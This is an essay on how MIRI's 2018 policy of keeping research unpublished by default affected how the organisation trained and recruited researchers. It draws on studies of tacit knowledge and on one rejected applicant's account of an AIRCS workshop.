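# How MIRI's 2018 Nondisclosure Policy Affected Mentoring and Recruitment

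## The 2018 policy and the costs MIRI expected

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It worked mainly on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems smarter than people to pursue goals that are good for people. In 2013, it cut back its public outreach and turned to mathematical research, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2023, it put policy and communications ahead of research (MIRI, 2024).

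On 22 November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that the organisation would keep most of its new results internal. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* presented MIRI as the first group to stop publishing everything it found, in a field where researchers routinely put papers online before journals review them. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because it would produce data about its consequences. Training and hiring are obvious places to look for those consequences, because until then people had learned MIRI's approach largely by reading its results and working on the problems it posted.

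### Agent foundations, deconfusion and the 2017 directions

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's first research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and asked what theory its designers would need before they tried to build one. The designers would have to make an agent that behaves as intended in unforeseen situations, accepts correction when they have made mistakes, and has the right goals to begin with. MIRI came to call this research "agent foundations."

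One of the open problems in the agenda, naturalized induction, starts from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction. Solomonoff's predictor is outside its environment. It receives one bit at each step and predicts the next ones, giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. A real machine, by contrast, is part of the world it has to predict. Soares and Fallenstein asked which possible worlds such a machine should consider, how to define simplicity for those worlds, and how to score its performance. They compared their task to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of ideal chess play as a search through the tree of possible moves. Building the full tree is infeasible, but trees and backtracking became the basic concepts of computer chess.

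By 2018 MIRI described much of this work as the study of embedded agency. Embedded agents are reasoners that are smaller than their environment, have no sharp boundary with it, must reason about themselves, and may contain parts that work at cross purposes. In the November announcement, Soares (2018) endorsed a text drafted by several staff members that described the purpose of the research as "deconfusion", which meant making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten he could only rearrange his confusions about it, but at twenty he could think about it clearly because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had worked out. He valued logical induction, MIRI's 2016 theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, for the same reason. No one was going to use the algorithm, but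 a few years earlier MIRI's researchers could not have written down any such theory.

Progress of this sort is hard to see from outside. Soares conceded that for the time being people had to identify it mostly through abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. A newcomer therefore needs what MIRI calls research taste, the ability to judge which problems, approaches and partial results are worth pursuing.

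In 2017 MIRI added a second programme, which grew out of separate ideas by Soares, Benya Fallenstein and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its researchers built software to test their intuitions about alignment. They wanted new foundations for optimization that were transparent by design, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters step by step. They also looked for parts of cognition they could make very transparent, and ran experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computational environment. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular among logicians. Outsiders learned little more than this before MIRI (2020) reported that the programme had "largely failed".

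### The rule and what it covered

Soares called the new rule "nondisclosed-by-default". Most of what MIRI's researchers found would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" it, even if nobody thought it dangerous. A decision to release would usually rest on "a specific anticipated safety upside" of publishing.

The announcement generalized a practice that was already well under way. In April 2017, *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) said that MIRI would keep its exploratory work out of public view at least through late 2017, with a review in the autumn. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) confirms that staff had been withholding a growing share of their results since early that year. Comparisons of MIRI's mentoring before and after the policy should therefore treat 2017 and most of 2018 as a transition rather than part of the open period.

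The policy's wording covers results from anywhere in MIRI, but in practice MIRI mostly kept secret its work on the 2017 directions, whose technical details Soares said it would not distribute "anytime soon". Work on embedded agency continued, and a good part of it still appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a public website for technical discussion. Two MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, had just written an introduction to embedded agency. Eight months earlier, MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) had listed introductory papers for each of MIRI's public research areas, but its progress ratings left out work that MIRI did not expect to publish soon. The change also affected public work. Soares wrote that MIRI had begun encouraging researchers to treat exposition as a secondary priority and to worry less about reaching a wide audience, which would make even public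 results harder for students to use.

MIRI adopted the policy mainly to speed up its research. Soares thought the danger from AI was urgent and writing up research was slow, and he doubted that half-finished ideas would help many readers. He also worried that an insight into alignment might help others build more powerful systems, in ways nobody could predict when the insight was new. Researchers who kept this worry in mind reported that they shied away from certain ideas and thought more freely at closed retreats. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues and assess its risks only if someone wanted to publish it.

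### How outsiders learned MIRI's approach before 2018

A student in 2015 could begin with MIRI's technical research agenda, which presents its open questions as technical problems and suggests further reading on each. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on subjects such as decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and corrigibility (an AI system's tendency to let its makers correct it).

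People who lacked the mathematics could use *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which Soares wrote for students who wanted to become MIRI researchers and for professionals from other fields. He started them on set theory, computability, logic and probability, then told them to choose one topic that interested them and gave a sequence of papers leading to its current state. He said people usually joined the team in one of two ways. Some built a relationship with the researchers at a workshop, although workshops were infrequent and had few places. Others made progress on the agenda by themselves. The fastest way to start was to read the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, find an open problem that people were working on, solve it, and post the solution. MIRI had opened the forum in 2015 so that researchers could discuss partial results, and Soares warned that many posts would be opaque to beginners.

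The second path let strangers show their ability on MIRI's actual problems before taking up anyone's time at MIRI. It also let them find out whether they liked the work. Both depended on MIRI saying publicly which problems it was working on.

Outsiders could also question the choice of problems. When Soares posted the first version of the guide, *MIRI Research Guide*, on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, a programmer commented that the reading list contained no standard AI textbook and that MIRI's work was irrelevant to anyone writing real code. Soares answered with the Shannon comparison and explained why he wanted to state the goal formally before searching for designs. Another reader replied that Shannon had at least known the rules of chess, and that MIRI could spend years on a framework while practical AI research showed it to be flawed. Soares agreed with part of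 this, and added that MIRI could not try every approach because "there are currently only three of us". Readers of the exchange could see a MIRI researcher defend his priorities against criticism, which a finished paper rarely shows.

MIRI also ran events for researchers. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes six summer workshops that introduced researchers to open problems, and the first Summer Fellows Program, a retreat run with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) credits the 2015 retreat with bringing in one full-time and two part-time researchers. In 2016 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a month-long colloquium series, which MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) presents as part of an effort to engage more with the wider AI community. Other meetings were for people who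 already knew the work, such as the decision theory workshop for long-time collaborators and staff mentioned in MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016).

Some of these channels had narrowed before November 2018, and secrecy was not the only cause. For 2017, MIRI planned more internal retreats and fewer events like the summer workshops and the colloquium, though it still ran three research workshops that year. It had also moved effort from broad outreach to closer work with researchers it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, partly because other groups had begun to publish on AI safety. MIRI had also only lightly updated its reading guide since 2015, according to a March 2019 note at the top of the page. In the same note, MIRI told software engineers that they could apply without prior familiarity with its research.

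### The costs Soares expected

Soares listed five ways the policy would make MIRI's work harder, and he expected the effect to be substantial. Two have little to do with training. Donors would find it harder to judge work they could not see, and secrecy would create social difficulties and logistical overhead. He thought MIRI could bear this better than in earlier years because money had become less of a constraint. MIRI had raised $5,849,500 in 2017, more than two and a half times its total for 2016.

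Soares listed recruitment first. MIRI would have a harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers, because sharing less research meant fewer chances to try out collaborations and notice which ones suited both sides. The open-problem path would be lost, since nobody can solve a problem on a forum if MIRI does not post it there. Soares promised to work hard to offset "some of the losses". He invited candidates to talk to Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who helped with recruiting, to attend a 4.5-day AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop run with CFAR, to come as interns or summer fellows, or simply to apply. These conversations and events would partly replace joint research as a way to attract and evaluate recruits. Anyone who wanted to join the projects MIRI found most exciting had to be in Berkeley, so a remote student could not learn them even as a junior colleague.

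Changes in the research made this first cost look smaller. MIRI had long demanded an extremely close match in research taste from its hires. Soares now thought it could relax that somewhat, because the new work seemed to "give out its own guideposts" and could make use of good engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI (2017) had already set a goal of hiring about ten new research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. If MIRI recruited well after 2018, the reason may therefore be that it was looking for more common skills, rather than that secrecy did no harm. MIRI (2018) said in its fundraising appeal that it still hired for agent foundations roles, "at a much slower pace", from people it had met through online forums, local study groups, visits and the summer programme.

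The policy would also slow down researchers elsewhere, who would no longer receive useful insights as MIRI produced them. Soares wrote that he was "not presently very worried" about this. He argued that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and that people who read MIRI's papers and tried to infer the motives behind them often misunderstood him deeply. He took this as a sign that they had gained little from the papers. That inference is reasonable for the average reader but weaker for the few outsiders working on the same confusions as MIRI, whom Soares discussed separately. He wrote that the policy would hurt MIRI's ability to collaborate with them on the new directions, which he called "a real cost and not worth dismissing", and he could only suggest that they get in touch or consider joining.

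The last expected drawback relevant to training was reduced feedback. Because MIRI would share less of its work, it would get fewer useful scientific insights from visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere. Soares proposed no remedy and expected MIRI to bear the full loss. He counted it as MIRI's loss, but visitors probably lost something too, because criticising an unfinished argument also teaches them how its author thinks.

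Soares listed costs to MIRI's own research, so students elsewhere who would learn less appear only as possible recruits, collaborators or sources of comments. Readers noticed this soon after Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement in a LessWrong post, *On MIRI's new research directions*. In the comments, Donald Hobson pointed out that the analysis left out new trainees, people who might work at MIRI in five years and were reading its output to find out whether they could. He suggested that MIRI post even rough scraps once it was confident they were safe. A commenter called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, though he understood the reasons for the policy.

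The omission follows from how Soares described MIRI's purpose. He wrote that MIRI focused only on making progress on the alignment problem, not on changing the field of machine learning, "nor on any other form of influence, persuasion, or field-building". He agreed that field-building could do a lot of good, but his impression, for which he gave no count, was that field-building already made up a large majority of the world's safety-motivated research activity. He thought MIRI was better placed to attack the problem directly. He also believed that conceptual advances tend to come from small communities and spread quickly once the ideas are clear. On that view, outsiders could wait for the finished concepts. Ben Pace, another commenter on LessWrong, called the policy "a very bad strategy" for building a field of AI alignment but still found it sensible, given what MIRI was trying to do.

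Soares wanted to find the right people quickly, so the policy would have failed by its own standard if it had made MIRI lose a good engineer. He had largely decided to accept that it might leave doctoral students elsewhere without a teacher. Even so, MIRI kept its summer programme, gave its new workshops a wider purpose than hiring, and offered to fund or help arrange funding for "deep, good, and truly new ideas" in alignment from people with no interest in its own agenda.

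## How research taste passes from one person to another

MIRI's workshops and summer programme could make up for unpublished results only if people learn research taste mainly from one another. Philosophers and sociologists of science have studied whether they do since the mid-twentieth century, mostly using physicists and engineers as examples. Much of their work starts from the idea of tacit knowledge, which came from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher.

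### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was a cyclist, who may ride well with no idea, or a wrong one, of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of knowing a thing. A person can attend to it, or rely on it while attending to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on his bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that people cannot say what they are relying on.

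Polanyi thought that intellectual skills work in the same way. A medical student can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but has to learn to recognise the disease at the bedside, with a teacher's guidance. A taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects. A teacher's instructions leave a gap that the pupil must close by intelligent effort, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell. Polanyi applied this to apprentices in a passage of *Personal Knowledge* that appears in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*. By watching and copying the master, the apprentice unconsciously absorbs the rules of the craft, including rules the master could not state. The apprentice has to trust the master's methods before he can explain why they work.

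Research taste looks like a tacit skill. A researcher often finds a partial result promising without being able to say exactly why. Such judgements are important in Polanyi's account of discovery. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, an introduction on the education site infed, describes the hunches and informed guesses of exploratory work as knowledge that people may be unable to state formally. At MIRI, Soares wrote that even the idea of deconfusion was "not trivial to transmit", and that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing and why.

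But some unwritten knowledge could be written down. Polanyi himself allowed that people can make a skill less tacit by studying its parts, provided they then practise putting the parts together again. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Soares gave an example of knowledge that had not been formulated. He apologised that his papers for academic publication explained poorly what had confused him beforehand and how the result showed that he was less confused. He knew of no AI journal or conference that would take a paper whose main point was a reduction in confusion. Readers of those papers therefore learned the theorem without learning why he had wanted it. Since Soares could name what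 was missing, he could probably have written down a good part of it.

### Copying a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It had first run two years earlier but had been a military secret. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins, a sociologist at the University of Bath, studied how other laboratories learned to build one. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking at each one for the names of others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, but he found no more. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to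 Britain.

Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, even with the help of unpublished reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve links he traced involved someone moving for a longer period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

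Laser builders often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other about the electrodes.

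The laboratories avoided sharing everything they knew mainly because they were competing. No one reported being refused a visit, but some hosts showed only part of their apparatus, or answered questions without volunteering anything. This works because visitors who don't know what matters can't ask about it. A MIRI researcher advising an outsider could leave the same gaps because of the 2018 policy rather than competition. The most open British laboratory was also the most advanced and had the least to fear from rivals, but its staff had limited time, and it became less accessible as the number of enquiries grew.

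Collins thought his argument also applied to theoretical subjects. Solving an equation depends on knowing how to use the symbol x, and nobody can list all the rules for that. But he conceded that a new experimental field was an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge, and that theorists in other studies had not been aware of learning much outside formal channels. He replied that people can be unaware of an important source, which is true but makes his claim hard to test. His findings therefore apply more readily to MIRI's 2017 directions, where researchers built software, than to its mathematical work. MIRI also lacked the laser builders' simple test of success, which was to switch the machine on.

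Better writing can also help. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001), a later study of attempts to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire, again stressed personal contact but suggested that scientists could make results easier to reproduce by adding a little more information to their reports. One article on the TEA laser already gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to build from it began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. Collins's general claims remain in dispute. The sociologist Pinch (2013) questioned some of his supporting examples and the conclusions he drew.

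### Judgement among nuclear weapons designers

Most of Collins's laser builders were free to publish, but nuclear weapons designers have taught their successors under much stricter secrecy than MIRI's. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked what would happen if the designers stopped work without training replacements. They concluded that later designers would have to reinvent a good deal that they could not simply copy. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which includes the article as a chapter, describes the two sociologists' interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, including designers and computer modelling specialists. The sociologists had no security clearance and discussed only unclassified matters, so they asked about the design process rather than the features of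 particular weapons.

By then the laboratories had put much of their knowledge into computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers still insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement, as Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) reported in the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The article put the number of fully experienced designers in the United States at no more than a few dozen, and falling fast as senior staff retired or left.

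These designers had relied on tests to show them and their colleagues whether their judgement was any good. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and many designers were uneasy about relying more heavily on simulation. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) described how those who had stayed were trying to train new scientists to maintain devices they could not test. An apprentice can learn a master's mistakes as easily as his skill if neither of them can tell which is which. This was a greater danger for MIRI, which had few working demonstrations to check its judgement against.

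MacKenzie and Spinardi also used the history of the first atomic bomb. The first plan for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos provided for 43 people, but in less than three years it had a technical staff of about 3,000, because the physicists had badly underestimated how much work would remain once the basic theory was clear. When they reached a branch of physics they knew less well, their work became too formal. According to MacKenzie, most of the simple, intuitive considerations that helped them really understand it came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced specialist in the British delegation. The Soviet Union later tried to copy the American bomb from a detailed description supplied by a spy, and took slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer, even though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. So even people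 who had worked there did not bring all of the necessary skill home with them, perhaps because a project of that size divides its knowledge among too many people.

The history does not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, since both countries also had to produce scarce materials. MacKenzie and Spinardi called their evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive, and noted that later programmes could learn from earlier ones how hard the task was. Their interviews also need some caution, because designers whose work was under threat had a reason to stress that nobody could replace them. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, recommended that sociologists study how people use the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge in labour conflicts and to defend their professional autonomy. MIRI also had a reason to emphasise tacit knowledge, because the less outsiders could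 learn from its papers, the less they would lose through its secrecy.

### Faraday's notebooks and Maxwell's equations

Soares defended the policy with examples from the history of physics and mathematics. In the nineteenth century, intuition helped Michael Faraday discover many electromagnetic effects, but he could pass that intuition on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later read Faraday's work and expressed its content in a few equations. Archimedes could solve some calculus problems about two thousand years before anyone had formal rules to teach. Soares argued that both fields began to grow quickly only after someone had made the intuitions precise enough for many researchers to share.

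On this account, most scientists lost little by ignoring Faraday's journal until Maxwell had distilled it, and Faraday did not need to urge them to read it. Soares thought most of MIRI's current research was, at best, rambling like Faraday's. He expected it to be distilled eventually, although most of his colleagues doubted that a solution to alignment would ever be as compact as Maxwell's equations.

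The argument is sound for people who only want the finished theory, such as students today, who learn electromagnetism without reading Faraday. But Maxwell had to read Faraday, and he could because Faraday had published his research. Soares himself says that Maxwell worked "by reading Faraday's work". Faraday could not have saved his notes for the right colleague, since Maxwell was born in 1831, the year Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction. The example therefore supports early release at least as well as it supports waiting. A rough record may be worth publishing even if most readers gain nothing from it, provided one of them gains enough to write the theory.

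Soares could answer that the person who would develop MIRI's work as Maxwell developed Faraday's might already work at MIRI, where colleagues could still read each other's rough ideas. He was also willing to share early with an outside project that was committed to the common good, careful about security and strongly interested in deconfusion. And unlike Faraday, Soares had to worry that his notes would help someone build a dangerous machine. Still, with fewer readers, there were fewer people who might develop the work in that way. Soares acknowledged that the later MIRI released a finding, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to duplicate it.

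Soares's examples are mostly about passing on concepts, but training researchers also requires passing on taste. A student who learns the modern theory of infinity avoids the confusions of earlier mathematicians, but does not acquire Georg Cantor's sense of which questions about infinity to ask. People can wait for someone else to distill the concepts, but if they want to help with the distilling, they need the taste much earlier.

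### Five channels, and what a publication ban does to them

A newcomer can acquire MIRI's taste, or show that he already has it, through at least five channels.

The most obvious channel is reading MIRI's results, which a publication ban directly closes to outsiders for all the work it covers. The laser study suggests that they lose little practical skill, since the papers mainly told readers what others had achieved. That knowledge was still useful, though. Most of the British scientists first heard that the laser worked from a short note in *New Scientist*, and a student who does not know what MIRI has managed to do cannot decide to follow it.

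Reading failed attempts may teach more about taste than reading successful ones, because they show where an experienced researcher gave up and why. The policy also hides these attempts from outsiders. Scientists publish few of their failures anyway, so the partial results on MIRI's research forum had been an unusual resource. Inside MIRI, the policy could have the opposite effect, because it makes half-formed ideas easier to share with colleagues.

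Someone who works beside an experienced researcher can watch him choose problems, drop them and change his mind. A ban on publishing still allows this kind of learning, but only for people whom the organisation admits and trusts. How much they learn also depends on whether colleagues may speak freely to each other, which a rule about publication does not determine.

Newcomers also learn when someone criticises their own attempts. Here too the policy limits learning without preventing it, because a student's work is not secret and a MIRI researcher can still comment on it. But outsiders can no longer try the private problems, and the critic may have to withhold his reasons when they rest on private results. Polanyi's apprentice follows advice before he understands it, but a student who never hears the reasons has trouble telling good judgement from confidence.

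Finally, an organisation can select people who already share its taste, which involves no teaching. Soares wrote that many of MIRI's staff had arrived with a taste for getting the foundations right, often from physics, or from programming with an interest in formal logic, probability or type theory (the study of how to classify the expressions in a formal language). Secrecy makes this selection harder because candidates see less of the work and so have less basis for judging whether they like it. They could still partly judge their fit from MIRI's public research. Soares told readers that if logical inductors did not excite them, the new directions probably would not either. Selection also makes the effect of teaching hard to measure, since a recruit who shares MIRI's taste after a year may already have had it on arrival.

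If Soares was right that outsiders had gained little from MIRI's papers, people who had only read them should have shown little of MIRI's research taste even before 2018. Recruits to the private programme should also have developed about as well as people who had similar contact with MIRI's researchers but worked in public. The policy would then have harmed training mainly by limiting it to the few people MIRI could take in.

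Critics such as Donald Hobson argued that future researchers needed the published work. If they were right, we would expect fewer strangers to have reached MIRI's standard after 2018, and MIRI to have relied more on people it already knew. We would also expect outsiders to have kept contributing to the public topics, but to have dropped the private ones or duplicated MIRI's results. Some of these effects would take years to appear, because the people Hobson had in mind were still learning.

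Both sides would expect a good mentor who published his research to produce good students, so that outcome does not favor either side. The more informative cases are people who had access to MIRI's researchers but had not seen the private work before they joined, and people who could read MIRI's public work but rarely met anyone who did it.

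## Recruiting engineers for research they could not see

In 2019 a programmer considering a job at MIRI could read about logical induction and embedded agency, but could not find out before joining what software MIRI was writing for its 2017 research directions. MIRI tried to make up for this by meeting candidates in person and paying them for trial work. It also required a looser match in research taste from engineers than it had from its mathematicians.

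### A looser match in taste

In the 2018 announcement, Soares had opened the new projects to good engineers as well as to mathematicians with MIRI's taste in foundations. Such a mathematician has little except taste to go by when deciding which confusion to attack and what would count as progress. An engineer on the new projects probably had more help, because he could build a program, run it and compare the result with what the group had expected. Soares thought that MIRI also understood the terrain better than before, so it could relax its demand for a close match in taste, though it still wanted people who were scientifically innovative and "fairly close on research taste".

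Candidates had little besides MIRI's public research to help them judge how close their views were to MIRI's. Soares suggested that people might well want to work there if they already thought that becoming less confused was a sane approach to alignment, and had been hoping someone would tackle that confusion with software and experiments.

Soares also listed what MIRI could offer, starting with work that he, Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and a number of other AI safety researchers believed had a significant chance of improving humanity's odds of survival. This gave readers who trusted these people's judgement a reason to apply, but anyone else would have wanted to judge the research for themselves.

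### Workshops, interviews and grants

In *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser*, MIRI (2019) said that its hires and job trials typically came from the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops, which it ran with CFAR. MIRI and CFAR paid all the participants' expenses. MIRI had run eight workshops that year and expected to run ten in 2020. It recruited mathematicians in a similar way through the Summer Fellows Program.

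The first AIRCS workshop took place in February 2018, according to an organiser's comment on Arthur Milchior's *AIRCS Workshop*, a rejected applicant's account of his experience. MIRI therefore did not create the series to repair the damage from its November decision, although it was already withholding part of its research by early 2018. Recent workshops were limited to about 15 participants to allow more one-to-one conversations. An experimental event that CFAR ran for machine learning researchers in 2016 had 23.

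CFAR (2019) reported in its *Progress Report & Future Plans* that it had spent about a third of its staff time on the AIRCS workshops since 2018. It described the curriculum as roughly half reasoning techniques and half material on the alignment problem, including approaches that differed from MIRI's, such as Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems by amplifying human judgement. CFAR mainly wanted the workshops to help MIRI's research, and said they made MIRI more familiar with its candidates.

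With AIRCS, MIRI and CFAR paid for travel and food and spent several days of staff time before they knew whether a participant was promising. Under the old arrangement, a stranger could solve an open problem on MIRI's forum before anyone at MIRI had spent an hour on them. CFAR's staff typically spent a third of their working days at workshops of all kinds, and five of the 13 long-term employees who had left by then gave burnout as a substantial reason for leaving.

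Buck Shlegeris, the computer scientist to whom Soares had sent interested readers, did much of the rest of the recruiting. He chose participants for AIRCS, taught there, and did most of the technical interviews for engineers. He spent about half his time on MIRI's private research, so he knew what the work demanded. But when he invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2019, he warned that there were many he could not answer because the work was not public. Soares had expected to lose chances to find out which collaborations suited both sides. MIRI could still learn a good deal about a candidate through a conversation with Shlegeris, but the candidate could learn much less about MIRI.

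Shlegeris also managed MIRI's retraining programme, which gave people grants to study machine learning for three months so they could move into AI safety. The programme probably helped other organisations more than MIRI. He recommended it to software engineers who wanted to become research engineers, for example on OpenAI's safety team, whereas MIRI's private projects used Haskell and looked for alternatives to standard machine learning.

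For people who wanted to join MIRI, Shlegeris recommended learning Haskell and some dependent type theory, which lets a programmer state precise properties of a program in its types. He thought it might even be worth taking a Haskell job in the hope of a later offer from MIRI, though he felt awkward recommending a strategy aimed at a single employer. One of his colleagues had worked in Haskell for a few years and found the experience very useful. But under the nondisclosure policy, an engineer who followed this advice would spend years preparing for work that MIRI could not show him.

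### Arthur Milchior's application

In February 2019 Yudkowsky shared a post in which Shlegeris urged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting to work there. Milchior, a French computer scientist, saw it and decided to try. He had been a postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory (the study of abstract computing machines) and had programmed only some of the time. He had come across MIRI through Yudkowsky's popular writing but was not sure what it did. He had read some of its articles and skimmed many others, and they seemed fun, but he had never found enough detail to imagine how to start implementing anything in them.

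The first stage was an online quiz from Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers. Milchior found it extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, he talked about his past work and his interest in MIRI, and was frank enough about his doubts that he expected the application to end there. In the second, he answered questions on programming and theory and did a short exercise. He got some answers wrong, including one about Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For another question, he correctly designed a data structure but could not prove how fast it would be. He realised afterwards that the proof was easy.

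MIRI then invited Milchior to an AIRCS workshop in California and gave him a two-day programming problem. It paid him for the 14 hours he worked, and two hours' pay was more than a French doctoral student earned in a day. He had never heard of an employer paying for a test. He wrote that at this point he still had "no idea" why MIRI found his application interesting or what he would do if he worked there. He hoped somebody would eventually tell him.

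Milchior went to the workshop about a month later. Most sessions lasted 70 minutes, and the organisers repeated each one for small groups so that participants could discuss it with the teacher. They taught CFAR's techniques for examining beliefs and resolving disagreements, and asked people to practise on a real problem, either about AI or from their own lives. Milchior did not know how to begin on AI, so he chose a personal problem. One of his biggest was that he needed a salary, which was awkward to discuss because the people helping him might also have a say in whether he got one. He felt the same awkwardness in the "circles", group conversations in which participants described what they were feeling. On the last day, the organisers asked him for feedback on the workshop before he had heard whether he would get the internship he wanted.

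In one session Shlegeris presented an argument about when human-level AI might arrive. As Milchior remembered it, he compared the computing done by all the neurons in the world with the power of present and future computers, and concluded that a supercomputer should already be able to simulate a human. He then asked the participants what was wrong with the argument, as he often did. Milchior answered that a simulation would need to include the brains' environments too. His real objection was that programs fail by default and work only when somebody has a precise plan and puts in the effort, as he knew from teaching beginners to program. He kept this to himself, partly because he doubted he could explain it well and partly because it "probably would not have helped my recruitment".

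This is a drawback of using the same event to teach and assess people. Newcomers learn judgement when an experienced researcher criticises their reasoning, but the researcher can only criticise what newcomers are willing to say. Milchior said openly that he was not convinced the danger was as great as the staff believed, but he still held back the objection that would have told Shlegeris most about how he thought.

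Milchior also wanted to know how a person could help with alignment. A staff member advised him to read the AI Alignment Forum, find a problem that people were discussing, and write down any ideas he had. Soares had given beginners much the same advice in 2015, but now it led only to the public problems. Milchior would have liked to ask why MIRI wanted developers and what he would do as one. He never did, because by then he expected a rejection and it seemed in bad taste to remind people why he had come. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI did not want to move forward with him "right now".

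### The replies to Milchior

Shlegeris replied to the post in detail. He called Milchior a really smart, good programmer who had done well on the two-day problem. But Milchior knew less about AI safety than many of the people MIRI considered, and before the workshop Shlegeris thought this would probably make him a poor fit for the time being. He invited Milchior anyway because it would be "really cool if it worked out", but concluded at the workshop that his guess had been right. He had told Milchior, truthfully, that he hoped they would keep in touch.

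Secrecy does not explain this rejection well, since the background Milchior lacked was available in the public literature, and he said he had mostly skimmed MIRI's part of it. But secrecy may help explain why he did not know he lacked it. Milchior replied that he would have liked to hear Shlegeris's guess beforehand. MIRI seemed so unusual to him that he thought it might equally want developers who got on with its staff and could teach themselves the rest. A detailed account of the job would have settled the question. A franker conversation might also have been enough, since Milchior admitted he had not asked for clarification and Shlegeris believed he was already unusually open with applicants.

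Anna Salamon, CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board, pointed out that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme. The organisers hoped that participants would go on to various careers in AI safety. She accepted Milchior's comments about what had distressed him and wondered whether they could find a better format. She wrote that they kept making small changes in response to feedback, but that progress was slow. Shlegeris agreed that the double role was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better.

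Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who had worked with MIRI for about 16 months, described his own arrangement in the discussion. He mostly worked on problems near MIRI's research that might otherwise get in its way, and sometimes helped with a private project when it touched on something he knew about. But some of what he wanted to do did not seem to work "behind closed doors", because he needed much more outside feedback. Soares had given him a lot of freedom to choose his work, and Kmett thought nothing else could have tied him to MIRI's cause so effectively.

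Kmett's comment is some of the best evidence of how secrecy affected recruiting, because he was the sort of engineer MIRI wanted. He disliked working entirely in private, and MIRI kept him by letting him do much of his work in the open. MIRI could make this exception for a programmer with his reputation, who also brought in other candidates through his contacts. MIRI would have found it harder to offer the same terms to a junior engineer hired to write its private software.

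Milchior's post is one person's memory of an intense few days, and he wrote most of it after MIRI rejected him. Other participants corrected several points in it. For instance, he reported that Salamon had given the group a rule against discussing AI safety with people who hadn't asked about it, but she replied that this was only her usual personal practice. A commenter familiar with such events thought he had found the mix of socialising and assessment harder than most people do. None of them disputed that he had gone through the whole process without learning what the job was.

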